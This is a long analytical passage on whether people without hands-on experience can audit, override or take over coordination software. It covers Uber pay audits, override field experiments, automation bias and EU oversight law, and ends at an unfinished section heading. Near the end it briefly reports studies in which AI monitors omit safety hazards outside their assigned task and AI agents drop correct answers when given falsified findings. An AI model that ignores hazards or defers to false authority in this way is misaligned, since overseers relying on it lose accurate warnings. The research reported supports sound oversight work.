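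Rosenblat and Stark report that the standard advice about surge pricing was "don't chase the surge". Drivers who rushed to a surging area often found that others had done the same and the higher price was gone. They could also get a request from just outside the area, at a lower rate. More than half of the drivers in Lee and colleagues' study ignored surge information, and one trusted his own knowledge because he had lived in the city for 35 years.

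Some of what drivers know about their cities, their passengers and the software would therefore help an overseer, but this knowledge is scattered, mixed with errors and often short-lived. The 21 drivers Lee and colleagues studied had driven for the apps for five months on average, and 19 of them worked part-time. By Uber's figures, only slightly more than half of the drivers who joined in 2013 were still active about a year later. Knowledge of the software also loses value when the company changes the rules, as Uber did in London in 2023.

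### Auditing Uber with drivers' own records

Before Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in Britain, fares depended on time and distance, and Uber took a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

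*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) draws on records obtained under data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data companies hold about them. The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests these records on drivers' behalf. The records of 258 British drivers covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Each driver's data typically came as 40 to 45 separate files with no shared trip number, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time.

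| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare (median) | 25% | 29% |
| Fares minus drivers' pay, per hour of driving | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but not for drivers' costs. The first row counts waiting time because a British employment tribunal did, and the Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. The last row compares longer periods, from January 2020 to February 2022 and from March 2023 to October 2024. Binns and colleagues do not say they adjusted that row for inflation, which was high in those years, so some of the increase may only reflect higher prices.

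Uber had told journalists that its average share of fares was stable, and the audit confirmed that the mean was still 25%. But the audit also showed that the mean is misleading, because Uber took a larger share of expensive fares, sometimes more than half, and lost money on some other trips. Suppose Uber takes 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £40 fare. Its average share is 25%, but a driver who sees only that average would not know that Uber keeps £15.50 of the £50, or 31%.

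Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Waiting time also rose, and in most months since 2023 drivers spent longer waiting for a request than carrying passengers. The waiting time is a finding about coordination, but whether it counts as a fault depends on whose time the auditor cares about. Having many idle drivers nearby helps passengers get a car quickly, and Uber doesn't pay drivers for the wait.

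This is good evidence that people who have never dispatched a car can find some faults in a system that does. But fifteen drivers helped the computer scientists decide what to measure, and drivers and passengers confirmed what an unclear field in Uber's files meant. One driver had already suspected that Uber was taking larger shares, because a passenger told him they had paid £64 for a ride that earned him £32, but it took the pooled records to establish a pattern.

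Binns and colleagues set out the audit's limits. Drivers who join such a project may have had more trouble than most of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. Uber's share is missing for the year before dynamic pricing because the fare data in its files changed in February 2022. Demand, traffic and the number of drivers were also changing, so dynamic pricing may not have caused the fall in pay or the longer waits. The audit also can't show whether Uber sent the right driver to any particular passenger.

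### Did the new prices make drivers' knowledge useless?

Binns and colleagues also tried to measure whether drivers' accumulated knowledge still worked. They trained a statistical model to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as its distance and the time of day. Then they tested the model on trips from another year, using the score

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

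where $y_i$ is the actual pay for trip $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted pay and $\bar{y}$ is the average. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. A negative score is worse than guessing the average.

| Trained on trips from | Tested on trips from | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2023 | −54.02 |
| 2017 | 2023 | 0.79 |
| 2019 | 2024 | 0.83 |
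| 2023 | 2024 | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues emphasize the collapse in 2023 and conclude that what drivers had learned about pay may no longer help them. Their results are less clear. If the new prices had wiped out the old patterns, models trained on data from 2017 or 2019 should have failed too, but they did almost as well as a model trained on the new prices. Models trained on other early years scored very poorly. Such erratic results suggest that something also went wrong in the data or the models.

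The model is also a poor substitute for a driver. A driver may know things that aren't in Uber's files, such as when a concert ends, so the model's performance may not be the upper limit on drivers' knowledge that Binns and colleagues take it to be. The model predicts the pay for a trip whose length is already known, while much of a driver's skill is guessing where the next good trip will come from. Its high score for 2023 and 2024 suggests that drivers could relearn the pay patterns, as long as Uber doesn't change them again.

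*FairFare* (2025), an American audit, collected 76,625 rides from 45 drivers. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, and drivers received $13.60 before tips. The difference includes fees, so it doesn't show exactly how much the company kept. *FairFare* also notes that Uber acknowledges on its website that it tests prices and features in ways it doesn't describe. An outside auditor who averages several years of rides may therefore be mixing several pricing systems.

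### Do the engineers know instead?

Someone at Uber has to design these tests. This suggests the best reply to Vertesi and Enriquez, which is that the engineers and data scientists who build the company's matching and pricing systems may be its coordinators.

These people can know things that no dispatcher could. They have records of requests and trips across whole cities, including the requests that drivers turned down. They can also run experiments. A driver who wonders whether waiting longer brings distant requests can judge only from his own shifts, but an engineer could change the rule for thousands of randomly chosen drivers and compare the results. In a call with investors that Binns and colleagues quote, Uber's chief executive described an aim much like a good dispatcher's, "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based on each driver's preferences and behavior.

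Companies can also learn from drivers who try to outwit them. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 managers from ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers noticed couriers' tactics, interpreted them, and often changed the system to block them, so couriers who found a weakness in the software were helping the company fix it. Delivery platforms may differ from ride-hailing, however, because their software also has to coordinate restaurants or shops.

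Engineers lack the driver's knowledge of the particular situation. One of Rosenblat and Stark's drivers lost about half his pay for a trip because a drunk passenger said he had taken an inefficient route. Uber's record could show that the route was long, but not that the passenger had dictated it turn by turn. The driver got his money back by sending Uber footage from his dashboard camera. Some of the women drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed refused requests at night from men without a profile picture, and the software counted those refusals against the drivers like any others.

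Averages can also hide local problems. Suppose a city has 100,000 trips in a week, and roadworks outside a clinic add ten minutes to 40 of them. The average trip gets longer by about a quarter of a second. An engineer might find the problem by mapping delays street by street, but somebody would have to think of looking, and the map wouldn't show that patients were waiting at the wrong door. A taxi dispatcher would hear about it from the first driver who couldn't find his passenger.

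A driver can report such things, but probably not to anyone who designs the system. Rosenblat and Stark found that Uber's support staff, some working for contractors in the Philippines, mostly sent standard replies. Drivers wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages, hoping to reach someone with more authority. Cameras, or a button for explaining a refusal, would get more of this information into the company's records, but somebody who understood the work would still have to read it.

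The engineers hold a large part of the coordination knowledge, and their part is probably more useful for auditing patterns across a city. Drivers know more about an individual bad decision that affects them, but they can only override it by refusing the job or leaving the route, and they may lose access to the app for doing so.

Neither group could take over the dispatching by hand. If one person can assign a ride every minute, a city with 6,000 requests an hour would need 100 dispatchers at once. Ride-hailing companies can operate without a manual backup because their passengers can take a taxi or open a rival's app when the software fails. People calling an ambulance have no such alternative, and unlike Uber, an ambulance service already employs dispatchers whose knowledge it could lose.

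## Can people audit or override a system whose work they have never done?

The argument about eroding expertise depends most on whether overseers need the knowledge of people who have done the work. If they don't, an ambulance service can lose its dispatchers' knowledge and still oversee its software. A direct test would give the same coordination software to people who had done its work and people who hadn't, and count the mistakes each group caught. Nobody seems to have run that test with dispatchers or schedulers. But at several companies, researchers have tested the related question of whether the company does better when its staff can overrule the software.

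### Car parts, groceries and boxes

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, worked with an American chain that sells replacement car parts. Its software flagged poorly selling products for stores to stop stocking. The merchants, who choose what the stores carry, rejected more than half of these suggestions. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that for 12 months the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products.

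Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, although the overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for products new to the market. The overall effect was negative because most car parts are well established or in decline, and the software's choices were more profitable for those.

New products have no sales history for software to learn from, but the merchants could ask the manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, dealers order its replacement parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers see demand before the retailers do. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers talk about this demand all the time. The experiment didn't test this explanation. If it's right, the merchants' advantage came from conversations, as the dispatcher's knowledge of the pharmacist did, and a veteran who stopped talking to suppliers might lose it.

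A later experiment at a spare parts chain had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan and colleagues let merchants change the sales forecasts that went into the inventory software. Profit rose by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving the software alone. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers. The results may differ because merchants in the earlier experiment could reject the software's decision outright, while here they added what they knew and the software still worked out the order. But the two experiments also concerned different decisions.

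Supermarket managers have improved on software too. *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2007) analyzed orders for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones. They allowed for the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales from keeping shelves full, which the ordering system left out. But when the researchers wrote a rule that imitated the managers' changes, it spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. The company could therefore have kept the managers' knowledge in a rule, without the managers.

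In warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, packers get instructions from software on which items to put in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that packers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, which made packing slower overall. The researchers distinguish "information deviations", in which the worker has information the algorithm lacks, from "complexity deviations", in which the worker can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. They built an algorithm that predicted when a packer would switch to a larger box and adjusted the instructions in advance. In an experiment with randomly assigned orders, the share of targeted packages that packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing the targeted packages took 4.5% less time.

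These studies compare people's decisions with the software's. They don't compare veterans with newcomers, so they show when human knowledge is useful but not how much practice it takes to get it.

### When an override makes things worse

Whether an overseer's changes help depends partly on how often the software is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of its decisions that are bad, $h$ the share of bad decisions the overseer fixes, and $f$ the share of good decisions she spoils. If fixing a decision gains as much as spoiling one costs, her changes help only when

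$$p\,h>(1-p)\,f$$

Suppose the dispatcher reviews 300 assignments, fixes 60% of the bad ones and spoils 5% of the good ones. If 60 of the 300 are bad, she fixes 36 and spoils 12. After a software update, only six of the 300 are bad. She now fixes about four and spoils about 15, although her skill hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, but something similar probably happened with the car parts, where the software was weak on new products and strong on old ones.

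The two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. A dispatcher who makes 15 routes a few minutes longer but stops one van from missing the hospital has probably done well. A company that judged her by average driving time would conclude that she had done badly.

People also find it hard to tell when their own knowledge is worth acting on. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in the journal Management Science, describes demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. People tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something it lacked. Suppose the software forecasts 100 parcels, the dispatcher expects 140, and she settles on 120. She has given the software too much weight if she knows about a street festival that the software missed, but too little if she only has a hunch.

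Telling people which information the algorithm used reduced the problem. This supports the view that overseers don't need hands-on experience, because a newcomer can read a list of inputs. But the list helps only someone who also knows about the festival.

### Does experience make overrides better?

Radiologists provide some of the best field evidence. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018) analyzed 2.4 million readings of medical scans by doctors who each had an assigned queue but could take the scans in a different order. Scans were assigned to queues at random, which made it possible to estimate the effect of reordering. More experienced doctors reordered scans more often. Reordering slowed doctors down, mainly because choosing the next scan took time, but it slowed them less as they gained experience.

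Experience therefore made these overrides more frequent and less harmful, but they still slowed doctors down on average. The trade publication Health Imaging quotes the researchers' estimate that following the queue would have saved 2,494 hours a year and raised annual profit by 3%. That estimate counts only speed, and a doctor who looks for the most urgent scan first may be right to do so even if it takes longer.

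Experienced people can differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* examines bail decisions, in which judges can overrule an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. All of these judges were still making bail decisions, so fading skill probably doesn't explain the failures. A company that keeps one experienced overseer therefore can't assume that person will override the AI well.

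Some mistakes seem to come from how people interpret what they see at work. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* analyzes orders for perishable goods at a European supermarket chain. Staff reduced the software's proposed order in about 21% of cases when the product had recently sold out, compared with about 15% when it had not, even though a product that sells out usually needs a larger order. They probably did this because they treat sales as demand. If a store has 20 salads and sells them all by noon, its records show 20 sales but not the customers who found an empty shelf. Software that estimates the missing customers might propose 35, which looks like too many to someone who remembers selling 20.

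These reductions made further shortages more likely. In a simulation, blocking them after a recent shortage reduced the problem at little extra cost. The paper also cites laboratory research in which professionals were just as prone as students to anchoring, a related error in which people stay too close to a familiar number. Someone can do a job for years and keep making the same mistake.

An overseer's knowledge doesn't improve a decision if the overseer gives in to somebody else. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a company that used a model to recommend which products to stock. When its managers overrode the model for company-owned stores, they removed a recommended product only 7% of the time. For independent stores they did so 37% of the time, in line with what the owners wanted, and the decisions were worse.

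### Accepting what the screen shows

Automation bias can lead to what *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of omission and commission. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. At the depot, the dispatcher might not notice that the trailer will leave before the garage's return arrives, because the software gave no warning. In a commission error, people follow wrong advice. She might rightly plan for the bridge to stay closed, then change the plan because the screen shows the bridge as open.

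The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The bias varies with the task, the interface design and whether people are accountable for the result. People may overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. They would often be right about the system's judgment, which makes the bias hard to overcome.

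Expertise doesn't prevent this. Nearly a third of the veteran airline pilots in the simulator never checked a faulty altimeter against the others. People can also trust a system too little. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers make larger corrections after an AI system's poor forecasts than after equally poor forecasts from a conventional model. An overseer may therefore trust the software too much until it fails, then too little for a while afterward.

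### Supervising an AI programmer

The experiment that comes closest to testing the value of hands-on experience involves programmers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but had a hidden fault in two. For example, one program that added up a customer's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

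People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults with results. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is the most direct support for the claim that oversight needs expertise in the work itself, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and participants rated their own skill.

It is also good evidence that expertise isn't enough, since the advanced programmers missed about four hidden faults in ten. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 they only did something general, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the fault, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant. They rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed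 the fault.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because the second figure comes from six people. People also fixed more hidden faults in the second half of the experiment (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their earlier programs had done. Feedback may teach people what to check, but practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement.

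A better display helps less than one might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an AI agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 people. In the first, people worked with the agent on several tasks. One was to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and they ended up with the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts. The researchers later designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Many who accepted wrong answers said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

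Programming differs from coordination because a program can be tested. Anyone who suspects the refund fault can enter a charge and an equal refund and check whether the balance is zero. The dispatcher can't run a test like this to decide which driver to believe about the bridge.

### Does adding a human overseer help at all?

*Algorithmic Management with Human Oversight* (Schauer, Schikowski and Schnurr, 2025), presented at the European Conference on Information Systems (ECIS), describes a controlled experiment comparing human management, algorithmic management, and algorithmic management with human oversight. The experiment measures the quality of decisions and how much workers trust them. The abstract reports "preliminary findings" that adding oversight can improve both, but doesn't give the number of participants or the size of either effect. These findings are a reason to expect that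 oversight can work, but they don't help in deciding who should do it, because the experiment doesn't compare overseers with and without experience.

In another experiment, Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, 2024) gave 292 people a prediction task online. Participants were more willing to take an algorithm's recommendation when a human was involved, but the resulting predictions were less accurate. Adding a human overseer can therefore reassure people without improving decisions. In a policy brief on European AI rules, Walter (2023) argues for using human monitors only in cases where they have been shown to prevent harm.

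### The case for doing without experience

The merchants, judges and supermarket staff all knew their work, but many of their changes made things worse. A company might reasonably conclude that it should stop relying on experienced people to check the software and use other methods, of which it has at least five.

| Method | A failure it would catch | A failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome statistics | Deliveries to one district have been late every week since an update | A garage gives up waiting and quietly moves to another carrier |
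| Random checks of decisions | The software puts chilled medicines in vans without refrigeration | The pharmacy keeps getting the driver who quarreled with the pharmacist |
| Simulation | The plan collapses if two vans break down on the same morning | Drivers stop reporting road closures because nobody answers the phone |
| Comparison with a second system | A programming error makes one system ignore customers' opening hours | Both systems use a map that shows the closed bridge as open |
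| AI that monitors AI | Thirty drivers' messages, weeks apart, all mention the same blocked loading bay | A driver has worked fourteen hours, but the monitor's task is to look for late deliveries |

Outcome statistics are the most powerful of these methods for finding patterns. The audit of Uber's pay found a pattern across more than a million trips that no dispatcher could have seen from the desk, although drivers helped the researchers decide what to measure. Statistics fail when nobody records the harm, as with the customers who found an empty shelf. Workers may not report harm either. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) attributes this tolerance to workers' muted emotional response when AI, not a person, evaluates them. At a firm where workers responded this way, an auditor who waited for complaints or a fall in output would find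 nothing wrong.

An audit also depends on choosing the right statistic. In Kesavan and colleagues' second experiment, better forecasts did not necessarily mean higher profits, so an auditor who scored the merchants on forecast accuracy could have misjudged them.

Random checks allow an auditor to make up for a lack of skill with time. If a share $p$ of decisions have a fault and the auditor recognizes a share $r$ of the faults she looks at, her chance of finding at least one in $n$ checks is

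$$1-(1-pr)^n$$

Suppose 1% of decisions are faulty and an auditor checks 300. If she recognizes every fault she sees, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If auditors instead recognize faults as often as the programmers fixed them, an advanced auditor has an 82% chance and a beginner about 40%. The beginner could reach 95% by checking about 1,800 decisions. An audit may leave enough time for that, but someone who has to override a decision before the van leaves can't make up for inexperience by checking more decisions.

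This assumes that the beginner misses faults by chance. If she doesn't know that the pharmacist quarreled with a driver, she will miss that fault in all 1,800 checks. In the programming experiment, the share of people who fixed the hidden fault ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so some faults escape nearly everyone.

A company can simulate a bridge closure to see how its software would handle one. People who do the work can also try a simulated system before the real one affects them. In an OECD project, workers at three German manufacturing firms tried a simulated algorithmic management system. Consultations between workers, managers and works councils then led to designs that they judged would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. This worked partly because the people consulted knew the work, so simulation draws on experience as much as it replaces it.

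A second system is useful even if it is no better than the first, because an overseer can look where the two disagree. A program trained on old routes, for example, could flag any plan that departs sharply from what the dispatchers used to do. In Wang and colleagues' field experiment on loan applications, also described in Management Science's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, people and algorithms together did better than either alone. The gain was largest when evaluators took inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign that they should overrule it.

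AI monitors may become the best substitute. They can read every message and check every assignment, and they don't lose concentration after half an hour as Bainbridge's operators did. But they have weaknesses that resemble people's. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) concerns AI models that omit a safety hazard they would otherwise report because it lies outside their assigned task. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), AI agents answered a question about a medical image correctly and then received a false finding. They gave up the right answer far more often when the finding was quoted from a radiologist than when it came from a software tool. The two findings were also delivered in different ways, so the radiologist's authority may not have been the reason. Still, an AI monitor at the depot might drop a correct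 warning about the bridge because a driver confidently wrote that the bridge was about to reopen.

Together, these methods would probably be better than a lone dispatcher at finding recurring faults. Their main shared weakness is that they rely on records, or on someone noticing that a record is missing. An auditor can reduce this weakness by asking the drivers, the garage staff and the pharmacist what has gone wrong lately. She can do that without years at the dispatch desk, as long as there are people who still know the work and are willing to tell her.

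### Running the depot by hand

Most of these methods can find faults but can't plan twelve new routes. The second system is the exception, because it could take over when the first one fails. For a company that can afford one, this is the best argument against keeping people who can plan by hand. The argument fails if both systems depend on the same network, map or supplier, or if the bridge closes on a day when neither system has good information.

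*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) draws on engineering and management to describe what being in control of something requires. The requirements include being able to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. At the depot, the dispatcher would have to find out where the vans are, plan the routes and reach the drivers, all before the deliveries are due. Practice mainly helps her plan, though knowing whom to ring also helps her find out what is going on. But if the drivers' phone numbers were in the system that failed, even a dispatcher with 20 years' experience could do very little.

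The account is conceptual and doesn't measure how much skill a takeover needs. The override experiments don't either, because the software kept running and people changed one decision at a time. The best evidence comes from other kinds of work. The Finnish accountants could not take over fixed-asset accounting correctly, and most of the pilots made errors when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Neither study included a comparison group that had stayed in practice, but coordinating twelve vans at short notice would probably also be hard to take over without practice.

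### How much experience each job needs

| Task | Hands-on experience needed | What the grade rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Little for patterns in the records. Some for faults that look normal, though the auditor can often get it from people who do the work. | Evidence for patterns, mainly from the Uber audit. Mostly reasoning for faults that look normal. |
| Override | A moderate amount, together with current information that the software lacks. | Field experiments for the value of information. Small or indirect studies for the value of experience. |
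| Takeover | A great deal, and recent. | Mostly reasoning, supported by the pilots and the accountants. |

The grade for overriding is the least certain. The retail experiments suggest that fresh information matters more than years in the job, but the evidence from programmers suggests that skill in the work matters too. A retailer could separate the two effects by giving some newcomers the merchants' contacts at the manufacturers, then comparing the new products the newcomers choose with those the merchants choose. If the newcomers did as well, overseers would need access to informed contacts more than practice in the work.

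## Does the law require overseers to be competent?

European Union law requires competent overseers for some of the software that manages people. Two laws from 2024 apply: the AI Act covers many kinds of AI, and the Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber that organize work through an app. A Dutch court has also ruled, under an older data protection law, on whether a company's human reviewers were more than a formality. Lawmakers wrote all three laws to protect workers and the public, not to preserve human expertise in coordination.

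### Which software needs an overseer

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that allocates tasks based on people's behavior or personal traits, and AI that monitors or evaluates workers. Such systems are classed as high-risk because they can affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights, according to the Act's preamble (*Recital 57*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

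Much of the software that replaces a dispatcher in allocating tasks would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) make this depend on whether the software takes account of something about the worker as a person. Punctuality, response times and customer ratings count, but a worker's availability, forklift permit or distance from the delivery address generally does not. The table applies the draft to the parcel depot.

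| What the software does | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Gives each stop to the nearest van with space | No |
| Gives certain goods only to drivers with the required permit | No |
| Tells the employee in charge that a parcel has left its route, without scoring the driver | No |
| Gives the best shifts to drivers who rarely turn one down | Yes |
| Rates drivers on deliveries per hour | Yes |
| Keeps a driver away from the pharmacy because of how he got on with the pharmacist | Yes |

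The last row is an inference, since the draft has no closely matching example. If it's right, the depot wouldn't need a competent overseer for ordinary routing software, even though a bad plan might strand four vans behind a closed bridge. The requirement would begin roughly when the software takes over work that depends on the dispatcher's knowledge of people.

An employer can't avoid the high-risk category by having a manager approve each decision, because the draft also covers cases where a person formally decides but relies heavily on the system's output. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a ride-hailing platform adjusts drivers' pay automatically. Human oversight "exists formally", but appeals rarely change anything, and the system still counts as high-risk.

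The Act lists emergency dispatch separately. AI that dispatches ambulances or prioritizes emergency calls is high-risk even if it uses only distance. The Act therefore covers the ambulance service, where people could die if a takeover failed, but probably not the depot's basic routing program. However, the guidelines are a draft, and courts ultimately decide what the Act means.

### What the AI Act asks of designers and employers

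According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, since people can know about the bias and still accept the system's wrong answer.

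The employer's central duty under Article 26, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, is to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because supervisors can't oversee much if they can see that a forecast is wrong but aren't allowed to change it, like some of the Polish warehouse managers.

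Neither article defines "necessary competence", which could mean understanding the software, the work, or both. Most of Article 14's list concerns the software, and a newcomer could learn much of it in a course. But noticing odd behavior sometimes requires knowledge of the work, including facts like the pharmacist's quarrel.

Oversight under the Act is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An overseer who noticed that older drivers were getting the worst shifts would serve that purpose. She might satisfy the Act even if she didn't know that the garage's return must reach the depot before the trailer leaves.

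The Act is better suited to audits and overrides than to takeovers. Employers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. Auditors can examine these logs, but the six-month minimum is too short to compare one December with the next. Overseers must be able to reject the system's output. If an employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and tell the supplier and the authorities.

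Article 14 requires a stop button or a similar way to halt the system "in a safe state". A routing program is safe once it stops, but someone then has to plan the vans' routes by hand. Neither article requires an employer to have anyone who can do this.

### A later start, and an exemption for old systems

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for employment systems and emergency dispatch to December 2, 2027. The stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

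The Act applies to a high-risk system that was put on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers the type and model, so the supplier can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whatever their age.

Suppose the depot buys a program in 2027 that rates its drivers and assigns shifts based on their ratings. If its design doesn't change significantly, the depot could still be using it in 2035 without any duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. Suppliers update software often, so whether the exemption lasts depends largely on which updates count as significant. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason to keep changes small.

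The same regulation weakened a separate duty on "AI literacy", the knowledge and skills people need to use AI sensibly. Employers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee any individual a particular level. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller firms, and didn't suit every company. Even the old duty would have done little to preserve coordination knowledge, because someone can be very good at using AI without knowing anything about the depot.

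### Platforms must protect people who overrule the software

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, is narrower than the AI Act but requires more. It covers ride-hailing, food delivery and other work that people get through digital platforms, whether or not the software considers a worker's personal traits. It doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse or parcel depot.

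Under Article 10, a platform must have enough people to oversee its automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to do so, including to override a decision. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise punish them for doing this job. At least every two years, it must also evaluate how its systems' decisions affect the people who work through it, with workers' representatives taking part. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account.

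The protection from punishment helps overseers who are competent but afraid to object. Amazon's managers in Poland may well have been competent to challenge the forecasts, but some were afraid to. The directive wouldn't have helped them because they didn't work for a platform. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no similar protection.

Article 11 lets workers ask for an explanation of an automated decision and speak to a contact person, who must also have the competence, training and authority for the role. If a worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. A driver disputing a fare could then talk to a person, instead of writing "escalate to manager" in the hope of reaching one, as some Uber drivers did.

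These rules could therefore bring some of the drivers' scattered knowledge to people who can act on it. But a contact person could handle each complaint fairly without telling an engineer that the map has the wrong hospital entrance.

EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, 2024). At least some started late. Hungary had taken no steps when the law firm CMS published *From gig to guarantee*. Irish legislation was still in progress when O'Byrne's *A practical roadmap for employer compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive* advised companies to start preparing. Both accounts predate the deadline, so they don't show whether either country met it. Delay matters to drivers because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline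 usually can't enforce these rights against a platform directly.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by a machine alone that seriously affect them. A company can avoid this rule by putting a person in the process, so courts have to decide how much that person must do.

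The best-known case on this question comes from Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers in Britain and Portugal after accusing them of fraud. It said that its software only flagged suspicious activity, and that employees on a risk team in Kraków, Poland, investigated and decided. Two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the district court accepted this as human decision-making.

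On April 4, 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected that view. Under the test, which comes from guidance by Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and consider all the relevant data. The court held that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' involvement was much more than symbolic. The drivers also had no chance to give their side before Uber decided. In a separate ruling that day, the court ordered Uber to tell drivers more about how its automated systems used their data.

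The number of reviewers therefore didn't settle the matter. Two people who read the same records and never speak to the driver may both make the same mistake. A reviewer who heard from the driver could also learn things that Uber's records leave out, much as the dispatcher learned about the bridge from drivers who phoned.

The court looked at what the reviewers had done, not at their job titles. By that standard, a reviewer whose skills had faded could fail the test despite having the right certificates. But a court gets involved only after someone has suffered serious harm and sued, so nobody will bring a GDPR case over a part that reached a garage forty minutes late.

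American rules are patchier. California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that use a test much like the Dutch court's, and businesses must comply by January 1, 2027. A business that uses software for important employment decisions can claim human involvement only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Illinois requires employers to tell people when they use AI in such decisions and forbids discriminatory uses, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring and promotion tools. Neither sets a standard of competence for overseers.

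### Green's objection

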